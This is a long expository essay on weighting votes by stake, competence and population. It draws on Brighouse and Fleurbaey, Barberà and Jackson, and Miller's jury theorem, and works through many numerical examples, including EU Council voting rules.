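Berndt Rasmussen illustrates this with Abby and Beth, who would gain the same amount of well-being from eating at home rather than at a restaurant. Abby is healthy and has good friends and a satisfying job, while Beth has none of these. Suppose f is the square root, and eating at home would raise Beth's well-being from 4 to 16 and Abby's from 64 to 76. Beth's stake is then 4 − 2, or 2, and Abby's is 8.72 − 8, or 0.72, so Beth gets nearly three times as many votes for the same gain.

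The adjustment can change the result when the two disagree. Suppose Abby's well-being would instead be 81 if they ate out and 64 if they stayed in, while Beth's figures stay the same. Without the adjustment, Abby has 17 votes to Beth's 12, so they eat out. With it, Abby has 1 vote to Beth's 2, so they stay in. Their combined well-being is then 80 instead of 85, but Beth's is 16 instead of 4.

This version requires more information, because whoever sets the weights has to know how well off each person could end up, as well as the difference between the options. They still don't need to know which option is better for whom, only that Beth, for example, will end up at either 4 or 16.

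Berndt Rasmussen shows that the same argument works for several other goals. For example, if the aim is to get as many people as possible above a poverty line, everyone who would be above it under one option and below it under the other should get one vote, and nobody else should get any. The theorem converts a view about which gains matter, and how much, into a number of votes for each person, so it doesn't support maximizing total benefit over other goals.

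### More than two options

With three or more options, each person needs a separate number of votes for each pair of options. In another of Berndt Rasmussen's examples, three people choose between cooking, eating out and ordering delivery. The table gives the benefit of each option to each person.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Eat out | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
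| Order a delivery | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With one vote each, cooking beats eating out, eating out beats ordering, and ordering beats cooking, all by two votes to one. This majority cycle leaves the group without a winner. When votes are proportional to stake, person 3 has one vote in the choice between cooking and eating out, two in the choice between cooking and ordering, and three in the choice between eating out and ordering. Cooking and eating out then tie at 2 to 2, and ordering beats each of them by 3 to 2.

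Cycles can't occur under these weights because the vote count for each pair equals the difference between two totals. If A has a higher total than B, and B has a higher total than C, A has a higher total than C.

Giving each person a single weight for the whole decision would lose this guarantee. Suppose each of the three had votes equal to the gap between their best and worst options, which is 2 for the first two people and 3 for the third. Any two of them could then outvote the other, and the cycle would return. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain that someone may care a great deal about A against B and hardly at all about B against C, so an average of the two would misrepresent both. They concede that setting weights for each pair may be tedious, and ten options make 45 pairs.

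People who vote on several decisions can also trade votes. In a further example from Berndt Rasmussen, three people vote on where to eat and which film to watch. Person 1 has a stake of 5 in eating out and 5 in watching a comedy. Person 2 has a stake of 5 in eating at home and 1 in the comedy. Person 3 has a stake of 1 in eating out and 5 in a horror film. If they all vote for what they want, with votes weighted by stake, eating out and the comedy each win by 6 to 5. But if persons 2 and 3 agree to vote each other's way on the questions they care less about, eating at home and the horror film win by 6 to 5. The two traders each gain 4 units and person 1 loses 10, so the total falls by 2.

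Each trader would do even better by accepting the other's help and then breaking the agreement. Berndt Rasmussen argues that such deals should therefore collapse if everyone knows which decision will be the last, but may hold if the group expects to keep voting together indefinitely. Committees and parliaments usually expect that, so vote trading is a serious problem for the rule in the groups most likely to use it.

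### Votes and voting power

A person with one vote has no influence against three people with two votes each. The theorem shows why this is not a defect if votes match stakes and the aim is the greatest total benefit. The other three always favor one option by a margin of 2 or 6, so a stake of 1 can never change which option has the higher total. Any rule that gave that person influence would sometimes choose the worse option.

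For this reason Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply proportionality to votes rather than to a measure of power such as the Banzhaf index, which is based on how often a voter could change the result. They add that small groups can't divide power finely. In a group of two, either one voter decides or both have equal power.

At the other extreme, someone with more than half of the total stake decides alone. This also follows from the goal, because that person's gain or loss is larger than everyone else's combined. Letting one person decide is much harder to defend when votes are weighted by something other than how much the decision affects each voter. In *Swimming with Whales*, Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026) study blockchains whose users vote in proportion to their "stakes", meaning the tokens they hold. A few large holders can control the decisions. Someone with most of the tokens would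 win even on a question that hardly affected them and mattered a great deal to everyone else.

### Known stakes and unknown preferences

A vote is still needed when the stakes are known, because the weights use only the size of each stake, sᵢ, and the ballots supply its direction, xᵢ. How much the ballots add depends on the case. A planner can't tell which residents want a new road without asking them, but a landlord who knows that a customer is allergic to smoke already knows how that customer will vote on smoking.

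The size of a stake is often uncertain too. Berndt Rasmussen describes a proposal by Fleurbaey to weight each person's vote in proportion to their expected stake, the average of what it might turn out to be. This weighting maximizes expected total benefit if people's votes give no further information about their stakes.

Sometimes the way people vote does indicate how much they have at stake. Suppose each of ten residents is equally likely to gain 2 units from the road or to lose 10. They all have an expected stake of 6, so they get equal votes. If six vote for the road and four against, it wins, even though the six gain 12 units in total and the four lose 40. The group should instead count each vote in favor as 2 and each vote against as 10, much as a medical panel might give a physician's "healthy" more weight than the same physician's "sick". This is equivalent to giving everyone one vote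 and requiring more than five-sixths to support the road.

### How accurate the estimates need to be

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, discuss a proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to allow taller buildings, which would create more affordable housing but change the skyline and might shade existing homes. They suppose that 10% of residents are renters who could lose their homes and have a stake of 100 each, while the other 90% are homeowners worried about their property values, with a stake of 1 each. With equal votes, the proposal loses 90 to 10, even though for every hundred residents, accepting it would be worth 1,000 units and rejecting it only 90.

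Stake-proportional votes favor the proposal whenever the ratio of stakes is above nine, so the renters' stake doesn't have to be exactly 100 times as large. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) warns that some stakes may be impossible to compare, and that putting a price on them can leave out dignity, rights or irreversible harm. It recommends checking whether a result holds on other plausible scales. The housing result would hold on any scale that treats losing a home as more than nine times as bad as a modest fall in a home's value.

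Flanigan and colleagues also consider elections with any number of options, m, in which voters rank the options and each voter has a single weight. They measure a voting rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best option's total benefit to the winner's. Without information about stakes, distortion has no upper limit under any rule that doesn't use chance, because the losing minority's stake could be arbitrarily large.

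With that information, a simple rule has a distortion of at most m. Each voter's weight is the benefit they would get from their favorite option, and the option with the most weighted first-choice votes wins. Let W be the sum of the weights. The winner's supporters have a total weight of at least W/m, which equals the benefit they get from the winner, so the winner's total benefit is at least W/m. No option has a total benefit above W, because nobody gets more from any option than from their favorite. The best option is therefore at most m times as good as the winner. The same limit applies if weights measure the gap between each voter's best and worst options.

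No rule of this kind can guarantee a distortion below m − 1 unless it uses chance. Suppose there are four options and three equal groups of voters, each with a different favorite but all with the same second choice. That second choice might be as good for everyone as their favorite, or it might be worthless to everyone. The rankings and stakes are the same in both cases. Picking the second choice may produce no benefit, while picking one group's favorite may produce only a third of the possible benefit. With two options, this uncertainty about the second choice doesn't arise, and the exact result of Brighouse and Fleurbaey applies.

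Stake weights make no difference to the worst case under most other common voting rules, because those rules can elect an option that nobody ranks first. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that this result may be too pessimistic, since such winners could be rare in real elections. Rules that use chance can do better, with a distortion that grows roughly with the square root of m.

Their most useful result for practice is that if the estimated stakes are wrong by up to a factor of δ relative to one another, the distortion is at most δ times what it would be with exact stakes. Suppose officials in Cambridge put the renters' stake at 10 instead of 100. The proposal still wins, by 100 votes to 90 for every hundred residents. If they put it at 5, the proposal loses by 90 to 50, and the residents miss out on an option 11 times as good as the winner. The bound for an error of that size is 20. Rough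 estimates rule out the most extreme losses but can still select the wrong option.

### Letting voters reveal their stakes

Officials may have no estimates of the stakes, or none they could defend in public. Berndt Rasmussen cites an experiment by Dimdins and colleagues (2011) in which people preferred voting schemes that gave more votes to residents with more at stake in a dispute over a construction site. But the experimenters told the participants what the stakes were. In a real dispute, the people with fewer votes would probably contest the figures.

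Flanigan and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same budget of voting weight to spread over several elections. The squares of a person's weights can add up to at most 1. Someone with stakes of 3 in one election and 4 in another then does best by choosing weights of 0.6 and 0.8, in proportion to those stakes. This assumes that voters rank the options honestly, have no idea how others will vote, and believe that their chance of deciding an election rises in proportion to the weight they put on it.

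In the pub, each customer would put a weight of about 0.96 on their group's question and 0.19 on each of the other two, and every group would win the question it cares about most. The budget works there because everyone has equally large stakes overall. It would not help the Cambridge renters in a vote on housing alone, because the homeowners would also spend their whole budget on it. Flanigan and colleagues therefore propose combining decisions so that everybody has a lot at stake in at least one. A city could pair a vote on public transport, which matters most to people without cars, with one on where to repair potholes. The researchers prove that the distortion in each election is at most m² times the ratio between the largest and smallest overall stakes.

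### Affectedness and nothing else

The political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca regard an equal budget as the democratic ideal. In 2014 they proposed that everyone should have the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue instead that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests, however many votes the person has on other decisions.

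Angell and Huseby base their argument on autonomy rather than total benefit. They hold that people should direct their own lives and, where a decision has to be collective, should at least share in making it, with a larger part in the decisions that affect them more. They support this with a case with the same structure as the pub, in which three people each lose the decision that matters most to them. Angell and Huseby do not want to maximize autonomy, however, because that might justify taking the vote away from a few people to increase the autonomy of many.

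Angell and Huseby challenge the equal budget with the example of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and acquire an interest in Australia's border rules. Since France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert's vote already gives him more power over the world, so Goodin and Tanasoca's view implies that he should have less say in Australia than Brita. Angell and Huseby find this unfair, because the two have the same interest in the Australian decision. The example is persuasive against equalizing people's power over the world, which seems the wrong thing to equalize. It is less persuasive against an equal budget of votes, because Albert and Brita could each divide their votes between two countries in the same way.

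An obvious objection to Angell and Huseby's view is that it would give more votes to rich people, who have property and investments in many places. They reply that a large sum of money need not be a large interest, and that a traditional way of life may matter more to a few poor people than an investment matters to a billionaire. They add that autonomy is more important for people who have little of it, which brings their view closer to the priority for the worse off that they reject in Brighouse and Fleurbaey.

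Angell and Huseby reject a function f that favors the worse off, partly because they think people disagree about justice and should settle the disagreement democratically. Such a function builds one view of justice into the weights before anyone has voted. The objection is strong, but it also applies to their own proposal, because somebody has to decide how much a fall in property values affects a person compared with the loss of a home.

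They also argue that under the priority rule, someone a decision hardly affects could have a larger stake than someone whose life plans depend on it, merely because the first person is slightly worse off than justice requires. But in the theorem, a stake measures how much the decision changes a person's position. Their conclusion would follow if it measured how far the person is from a just share. If f is the square root, a person who would move from 64 to 81 has a stake of 1, while a slightly worse-off person who would move from 60 to 61 has a stake of 0.06.

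Stake-proportional votes can also violate autonomy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that individual rights follow from proportionality because nobody else has a stake in what you think or where you go, but other people often do. Berndt Rasmussen adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a woman is deciding whether to marry Adam. If Adam has more at stake than she does, he would outvote her, and she would have to marry him against her will. Berndt Rasmussen proposes giving Adam no vote where using it would violate her autonomy. That is surely right, but it means that some decisions should not go to the option with the greater total benefit.

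Angell and Huseby also object that extra votes may not help the people who receive them. A badly off voter might support a candidate whose policies make that voter worse off, receive still more votes as a result, and help to re-elect the candidate. They direct this objection at the priority rule, but any weights proportional to stakes can magnify a mistake. In the Cambridge example, a renter who wrongly votes against the taller buildings moves 100 votes from one side to the other, which changes the margin as much as mistakes by 100 homeowners would. If five of the ten renters in every hundred residents make that mistake, the proposal loses by 590 to 500. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that good public debate will correct false beliefs before the vote, but they assume in their proof that everyone votes for the option that is better for them. The product sᵢxᵢ equals a person's gain or loss only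 if xᵢ has the right sign, and the size of the person's stake doesn't indicate how likely that is.

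## Delegates who vote for populations of unequal size

The theorem of Brighouse and Fleurbaey covers people who cast their own votes, but in many institutions delegates vote on behalf of others. Each EU country sends one minister to the Council of the European Union, and that minister votes on behalf of the country's whole population. If 62% of the citizens want a law, their minister votes for it, just as if everyone wanted it.

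Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, work out how many votes each delegate should have to maximize the expected total benefit to all citizens. Each delegate's weight should be the net gain that the delegate's population can expect when the delegate's side wins. For example, if 62% of a country's citizens favor a law, 38% oppose it, and everyone has the same stake, the country's net gain from the law is 24% of what it would be if all its citizens favored it. Nobody knows in advance how a country will split on each future law, so the weight has to be an average over the possible splits.

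### What a delegate's vote is worth

Let Gᵢ be the total gain to country i's citizens if A wins instead of B, with losses counted as negative. The council sees only the delegates' votes, so the best it can do is to choose A when the sum of the expected gains, given those votes, is above zero. If preferences in one country are independent of preferences in the others, only country i's own delegate provides information about Gᵢ. The expected total gain from A is then

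Σ E[Gᵢ | delegate i's vote]

Suppose delegate i's vote for A indicates an expected gain of wᵢ from A, and a vote for B indicates an equal expected loss. Each term is then xᵢwᵢ, and the sum is a weighted vote count. As on the expert panel, fixed weights may no longer be best if independence fails, for example if the Danish minister's vote also indicated what Swedes wanted.

When all citizens have the same stake, the weight is

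wᵢ = nᵢ(2qᵢ − 1)

where nᵢ is the country's population and qᵢ is the probability that a randomly chosen citizen agrees with the delegate's vote. A delegate who ignores the population has a q of 0.5 and should have no votes, however large the country. Barberà and Jackson note that a large country whose delegate is a dictator of this kind should have less weight than a small one whose delegate follows public opinion.

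### Countries of one, three and five people

Suppose three countries have populations of 1, 3 and 5. Each person is equally likely to favor either option, independently of everyone else, and gains 1 unit if that option wins and loses 1 if it doesn't. Each delegate votes with the majority at home, and the delegate's weight is the average margin of that majority.

| Population | Possible margins, with their probabilities | Weight | Weight per person |
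|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (certain) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 (1/4), 1 (3/4) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 (1/16), 3 (5/16), 1 (10/16) | 1.875 | 0.375 |

The largest country has five times the population of the smallest but less than twice the weight, because its citizens usually disagree and most of their gains and losses cancel out. If they always agreed, its weight would be 5.

Under the best weights, any two of these delegates can outvote the third, so the rule is equivalent to one vote per country. Its expected total benefit is 2.19 units. Weights proportional to population would let the largest country decide alone and reduce the expected total to 1.88. A referendum of all nine people would produce 2.46, so even the best weights can't recover all the information lost when delegates vote on people's behalf.

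In Barberà and Jackson's example, with populations of 1, 1 and 3, one vote per country gives an expected total of 1.75 and proportional votes give 1.5. The five people's preferences can fall in 32 ways. In six of them, proportional votes select the option that most people oppose, because two people in the large country outvote their compatriot and both smaller countries. One vote per country does so in only two.

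Maximizing the total can treat citizens very unequally. With populations of 1, 1 and 5, people in the small countries get their way 75% of the time and people in the large one 59%. If the large country grows to seven people, its weight rises to 2.19, more than the other two combined. Its citizens then get their way 66% of the time, and the other two people 50%.

### Opinion blocks and the European Union

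Real citizens don't form their opinions independently. Barberà and Jackson therefore divide each country into blocks of equal size, such as farmers or union members. Everyone in a block agrees, and each block is equally likely to favor either option, independently of the others. A country's weight is then the size of its blocks multiplied by the average margin, counted in blocks.

The weights depend on whether larger countries have more blocks or larger blocks. Take two countries with 3 million and 15 million people. If every block has a million people, the countries have 3 and 15 blocks, and their weights are in the ratio 1.5 to 3.14. With large numbers of these equal-sized blocks, the weight grows with the square root of population. But if both countries have three blocks, each with a million people in the first country and 5 million in the second, the larger country should have exactly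 five times as many votes.

These two cases match two real proposals. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave larger countries more votes, but the increase was much less than proportional to population. The Constitutional Convention of 2003 proposed proportional weights. If blocks contain a million people each, Germany, France and Italy should have weights of 7.3, 6.2 and 6.1. Weights calculated this way account for 96% of the variation in the Nice votes, compared with 81% for population alone.

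That close fit doesn't show that the Nice votes were efficient, or that the negotiators meant them to be. Hansen and Sørensen (2026), in *The Uncomfortable Truth About EU Enlargement*, describe the votes as the result of a bargain. France and Germany got 29 votes each, although Germany had about 39% more people, and Poland's 27 votes made it easier to win support for membership there. Barberà and Jackson treat the choice between the two systems as an empirical question about how opinion divides. They think the smallest countries probably have fewer blocks than the largest, which would favor weights between those of the two systems.

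The cost of choosing the wrong system may be modest. Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, considers a large number of countries in which citizens' preferences are correlated within each country but not across countries, so that proportional weights are best. Expected total benefit under other weights is then proportional to

Σ nᵢwᵢ / √(Σ nᵢ² · Σ wᵢ²)

which equals 1 when weights match populations. If half the countries are four times as large as the rest, square-root weights score 0.976, a loss of 2.4%, while one vote per country loses 14%. With the best weights in place of the populations, the same formula covers the opposite mistake. If square-root weights were best, a council that used proportional ones would also lose 2.4%. These figures are only approximate for a council of 27.

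### How large a majority to require

The Nice Treaty required 255 of 345 votes, or 73.9%, to pass a law. As with the ten residents voting on a road, the best threshold depends on how losses compare with gains. Suppose a country's expected loss from a law its delegate votes against is γ times its expected gain from a law its delegate votes for, with the same γ for every country. Then a law should pass when the votes in favor are more than γ/(γ + 1) of the total. The Nice threshold is best if γ is about 2.8, and the 65% that the Convention proposed is best if γ is about 1.9.

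If γ differs from country to country, a delegate's votes for and against need different weights, like those of the physician who over-diagnoses. Barberà and Jackson give an example in which two countries have a weight of 1 whichever way they vote. The third has a weight of 1 when it votes for change but more than 2 when it votes against, so it should have a veto, much like the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

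A law currently needs the support of 55% of member countries, together containing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page. The prospect of new members has reopened debate about this rule. Hansen and Sørensen report that countries with 30.9% of the population voted against the EU's 2024 Nature Restoration Law, and that if Ukraine had been a member, its added opposition alone would have blocked the law. A Franco-German working group has proposed setting both requirements at 60%. Considered alone, a 60% population threshold implies a γ of 1.5, so the change would be an improvement if the ratio of the harm from unwanted laws to the benefit of wanted ones is closer to 1.5 than to the ratio implied by the present rule.

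### Why delegates and voters can't simply report their stakes

A council could try to recover the missing information by letting ministers divide their votes. If every country had votes in proportion to its population and divided them as its citizens were divided, the result would be the same as in a referendum. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, show why countries wouldn't do this voluntarily. Whatever the others do, a country serves its own citizens best by casting all its votes for the option that most of them prefer, as all but two US states do with their presidential electors. Yet if no country has half the votes, some other rule for dividing each country's votes between the options would leave every country better off than when they all vote as blocs.

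Individual voters are similarly tempted to exaggerate. Suppose the five people in the workshop vote on which rooms to heat, each reports a stake from 0 to 10, and the side with the larger total wins. An engineer whose real stake is 1 does best to report 10, and so does everyone else. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves more generally that under any rule that adds up weighted reports of people's benefits, and gives more than one person a weight, people gain by reporting the highest possible value for their favorite option and the lowest for their least favorite. In the workshop, everyone's vote would then count equally, even though everyone knows that the engineers are about to leave.

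Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, study choices between two options, assuming independent private interests and no payments between voters. They consider only incentive-compatible rules, under which people do best to report honestly if everyone else does. They prove that, among these rules, the one with the highest expected total benefit gives each voter a fixed weight. This weight equals the voter's expected gain if their favored option wins, calculated from what the group knows before the vote.

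Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) set out the main step of the argument in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*. Everyone who prefers A wants A to be as likely as possible, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. If reporting a stake of 10 gave A a better chance than reporting a stake of 1, they would all report 10. An incentive-compatible rule must therefore give A the same chance of winning under both reports, averaged over what the other voters might report. Since a person's reported intensity can't change their expected influence, the group loses nothing by asking only which option they prefer.

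The weights are then derived in the same way as for delegates. Let aᵢ be person i's average gain from A when they prefer A, and bᵢ their average gain from B when they prefer B. *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli, 2015) shows in a short derivation that A should win if the sum of aᵢ over A's supporters exceeds the sum of bᵢ over B's supporters. If aᵢ equals bᵢ for everyone, these gains are the expected-stake weights that Fleurbaey proposed.

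Fixed weights will sometimes give the wrong decision. Suppose one person's stake is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and two others always have a stake of 2 each. The first person has an expected stake of 5 and so outvotes the other two together. When both of them disagree with that person, following the first person's vote gains the group 5 units if the stake is 9 and loses it 3 if the stake is 1. Asking the first person what their stake is wouldn't help, because they would always say 9.

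Fixed weights can still do noticeably better than equal votes. In the workshop, three people have a stake of 4 each and the two engineers have a stake of 1 each. If each person is equally likely to want either set of rooms heated, equal votes produce an expected total of 5.25 units, while stake-proportional votes produce 6. Azrieli proves that when people differ only in their stakes, the proportion lost under equal votes grows as stakes become more unequal.

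The theorem's result depends on several of its assumptions. A group that can impose penalties could penalize strong claims, so that only people with large stakes would make them. But the penalties are themselves a loss, and Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, finds that they are worthwhile only if the intensity of people's preferences varies a great deal, and that fixed weights are best otherwise.

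Without independence, tossing a coin can be better than following the majority. Suppose that whenever five people split three to two, the three have a stake of 1 each and the two have a stake of 2 each. The two should win because their total stake is larger, but a rule that let the smaller side win would reward people for voting against their own preferences. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that in such cases, tossing a coin unless the majority is large can be better for everyone.

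The group must also be free to give different people different weights. Azrieli and colleagues consider two people who almost always gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform and a third who almost always gains or loses 1. With fixed weights, the reform could pass whenever the first two want it, for an expected total gain of about 5. If the rule must treat identical reports the same no matter who makes them, the best rule that ignores how strongly people feel requires unanimity and yields only about 2.6.

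A rule that uses intensity can get back to about 5 by also passing the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1. But to keep people reporting honestly, it must also pass the reform when all three report −100. That combination would almost never occur, but few groups would accept a rule that adopts a reform because everyone strongly objects to it. The rule also requires knowing exactly how likely each stake is, so fixed weights are more practical where a group can accept them.

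### Equal influence for every citizen

*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) instead starts from the aim of giving every citizen the same influence on the result, whichever country they live in. Lionel Penrose formalized this aim in 1946, when governments were discussing the design of the United Nations.

In the countries of one, three and five people, a citizen's vote decides how their delegate votes with probability 1, 1/2 and 3/8. With one vote per country, each delegate decides the council's result half the time, so the citizens' chances of deciding it are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.19. In this example, those chances are also the citizens' expected benefits. Barberà and Jackson's weights maximize the citizens' total expected benefit, however unequally it is distributed. To equalize the citizens' chances, the three delegates would have to be decisive in the ratio 1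 to 2 to 2.67, which no weights can achieve with only three delegates. With many countries, weights can come close, and Penrose's solution was to make each delegate's chance of being decisive proportional to the square root of the population.

Kurz and colleagues extend the analysis to choices along a scale, such as a tax rate. Each delegate takes the position of the median citizen at home, and the council adopts the position of the weighted median delegate. In a country of n citizens, each has a 1/n chance of being the median, so a country with four times the population needs a delegate who is decisive four times as often to give its citizens equal influence. If citizens' views are independent, the larger country's median varies half as much, which puts its delegate near the middle of the council twice as often. The larger country then needs only twice the votes, as under the square-root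 rule.

This result is fragile because the larger country's delegate loses nearly all of that advantage if citizens of the same country share even a slight common attitude. Kurz and colleagues give a formula for normally distributed views. By that formula, a country of 4 million people should have 3.98 times as many votes as a country of 1 million, instead of twice as many, even if the variance of national attitudes is only one ten-thousandth of the variance among individuals. Nearly proportional weights therefore suit the goal of equal influence in most realistic unions, as they suit the goal of maximizing total benefit when larger countries have larger blocks.

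A third aim is to match the result of a referendum as closely as possible. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) does this by minimizing the "democracy deficit". In Kikuchi's model, when stakes are equal and there are many countries, the weights that maximize expected total benefit also minimize the chance that the council chooses an option most citizens oppose.

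Even when the aims favor similar weights, they imply different views of what citizens are owed. Barberà and Jackson prove that if all countries have the same number of blocks, the best weights let citizens of larger countries get their way at least as often as citizens of smaller ones. Kurz and colleagues would equalize each person's chance of changing the result, which is different from the chance of getting the result they want. Their aim also leaves out stakes, so citizens of a landlocked country would have as much influence over fishing rules as citizens of a coastal one. Equal influence is easier to defend in a constitution that must cover every future law than in a vote on fishing alone.

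## Voters who misjudge their own interests

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proof works only if people vote for the option that is better for them, and they don't always. Berndt Rasmussen points out that some voters want something other than their own good or the group's. Others have false beliefs about which option is better for them, and a few know what they want but mark the wrong box or give in to threats. A generous vote can also do harm. Suppose Charlie, who has three votes because of a larger stake in the decision, wants to please Abby and Beth and so votes to eat out. The friends then go out by five votes to none, and Charlie loses 3 units while the other two gain 1 each.

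Voters probably act against their own interests more often from ignorance than from generosity. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, restates the economist Anthony Downs's argument that ignorance can be rational. Information takes time to gather, and one vote among thousands almost never changes the result, so most people have little reason to find out which option would serve them better. Miller adds that a few facts are often enough to choose correctly between two options. If so, most voters' competence p lies between one half and 1, where p is the probability that a voter chooses the option that serves them better, after allowing for mistakes of every kind.

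### What a fallible ballot is worth

Take a person with stake s and competence p who votes for A. With probability p the ballot is right, and A would bring this person a gain of s. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, and A would bring a loss of s. The expected gain from A is therefore

p·s − (1 − p)·s = s(2p − 1)

A vote for B indicates an expected loss from A of the same size. This assumes that each option was equally likely beforehand to be the better one for this person, and that p is the same whichever option is better. If people's interests and mistakes are also independent of one another's, other people's ballots add nothing to what a person's own ballot reveals about their gain. The expected total gain from A is then

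Σ xᵢ · sᵢ(2pᵢ − 1)

The group maximizes expected total benefit by choosing A when this sum is above zero, so each person should have sᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) votes.

The formula for delegates, n(2q − 1), has the same form, with population in place of stake and agreement with citizens in place of accuracy. A fallible voter is like an unreliable delegate who represents one person. Both formulas are special cases of weighting by expected gain, the principle behind Azrieli and Kim's theorem. When accuracy varies with the size of the stake, calculating the expected gain directly is safer than putting averages into the formula. Suppose a voter is equally likely to have a stake of 1 and vote at random, or to have a stake of 9 and be right 90% of the time. The expected gain is half of 9 × 0.8, or 3.6. The formula gives only 2 if we use the average stake of 5 and the average accuracy of 0.7.

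If all voters are equally competent, the factor 2p − 1 is the same for everyone and does not affect the result. Stake-proportional weights therefore remain the best when voters make mistakes, as long as they are all equally likely to err and are right more often than not.

Unequal competence can change whose preference should prevail. Suppose Abby, Beth and Charlie are choosing between two restaurants, and Charlie still has three times as much at stake as either friend. Abby and Beth know both places and are each right 90% of the time about which they would enjoy more. Charlie hasn't seen the prices and is right only 60% of the time. Under stake-proportional weights, Charlie's three votes outweigh the other two, and the chosen restaurant is better for the group than the other by 0.6 units on average. The best weights are 0.8 each for Abby and Beth and 0.6 for Charlie, so any two of them can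 outvote the third, and the average advantage rises to 1.1 units. Showing Charlie the menus would be better still. If all three were always right, letting Charlie decide would bring an advantage of 3 units.

### Why competence no longer enters as log-odds

The log-odds rule also gives more weight to more competent people, but by a different amount.

| Competence, p | Linear factor, 2p − 1 | Log-odds weight |
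|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

For voters who do only slightly better than chance, the linear factor and the log-odds are nearly proportional, so with equal stakes either would give much the same result. The log-odds grow faster as voters become almost always right. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the linear factor increases about 5 times and the log-odds about 11 times.

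On a panel with a shared goal, someone who is never wrong should decide alone, because their vote shows which option is best for everyone. In the private-interest model, someone who is certain of their own interest has a weight of exactly s, and their vote doesn't show what anyone else stands to gain.

The same difference can reverse a decision when no voter is certain. Under log-odds weights, one person who is right nine times in ten outvotes five people who are right six times in ten, by 2.20 to 2.03. If the six are voting on their own interests and have equal stakes, the five should win by 1.0 to 0.8, because each of their ballots, though weak evidence, concerns a different person's gain.

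The linear factor also makes a near-perfect voter's exact competence matter much less. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 gives a voter 2.3 more votes under the log-odds rule, but increases their weight here by less than 2%.

Estimating p is difficult because nobody can observe a person's true interest, which Miller defines as the preference they would have if they were completely informed. A panel can check its members' past forecasts against what happened, but few institutions could keep a similar record of how often people were right about what was good for them, and few would be trusted to keep one.

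A voter's weight is negative when p is below 0.5. Berndt Rasmussen reports that Fleurbaey considered weights "jointly proportional" to stakes and an index of reliability, which would also be negative for such voters, but dismissed them as having no practical interest. Voters who knew that their weight was negative would vote for the option they thought was worse for them. Someone with a p of 0.3 who wrongly believed that A was better for them would then vote for B, and the negative weight would make this vote count as support for A, leaving the mistake uncorrected. A minimum weight of zero would remove that incentive, and Fleurbaey's objection doesn't apply to weights that are all positive.

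### Miller's theorem for conflicting interests

Most elections use equal votes and make no attempt to measure accuracy. Miller's jury theorem for conflicting interests, first published in 1986, shows when a majority will nevertheless get what serves it. Let M be the share of voters who are better off with one option, with M above one half, and let everyone be right about their own interest with probability p. Supporters of that option come from two sources, members of the larger group who are right and members of the smaller group who are wrong. The option's expected share of the vote is

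pM + (1 − p)(1 − M)

If M is 60% and p is 0.75, the larger group's expected share of the vote is 45% plus 10%, or 55%. Some of the mistakes cancel because each group loses votes to the other. The larger group loses more, so its expected margin shrinks, but its expected share stays above 50% as long as p is above one half and the same for everyone.

Chance can still reverse the result, especially in a small group. With the same p, if five voters divide three to two, the larger side's option wins only 62% of the time, which is less often than a single voter is right. If the division is 60% to 40%, the larger side's option wins about 87% of the time with 100 voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000. Miller's theorem states that in a large enough electorate, the majority's interests are more likely to prevail than any one voter is to be right, and that the probability of their prevailing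 approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

The theorem also covers groups that differ in competence. If p is now the average competence of the larger group and q that of the smaller one, both above one half, the majority will probably prevail in a large electorate when

M/(1 − M) > (q − ½)/(p − ½)

Multiplying out gives M(2p − 1) > (1 − M)(2q − 1), where each side is one group's net contribution to the vote. If the groups divide 60–40 and p is 0.6, the smaller group needs a q of only 0.65 to tie in expectation. At a q of 0.7, the majority's option has an expected vote share of 48%, and its defeat becomes more certain as the electorate grows. Miller concludes that unequal information endangers a large electorate more than a generally low level of information does.

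Wolff's mixed-motives example, in which 52% vote for the option that is worse for the majority, fails this condition. The larger group is 1.5 times the size of the smaller, but it would need to be more than 1.67 times the size. The public-spirited larger group is right only 80% of the time, which is 0.3 above one half, while the self-interested smaller group is always right, which is 0.5 above, and 0.5/0.3 is about 1.67. At these sizes, the larger group would have to be right more than five times in six to win.

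Berndt Rasmussen attributes this result to voters' errors, not to their mixed motives. Wolff might have accepted that errors play a part. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) quotes his statement of the key assumption, that "morally motivated individuals can make a mistake about what morality requires". But errors alone don't produce the result. If members of both groups voted for themselves and were right 80% of the time, the option that is better for the majority would win with 56%. It loses in Wolff's example because only one group makes mistakes. Mixed motives may well cause such an imbalance in practice, since it is often easier to know what is good for oneself than what is good for most people.

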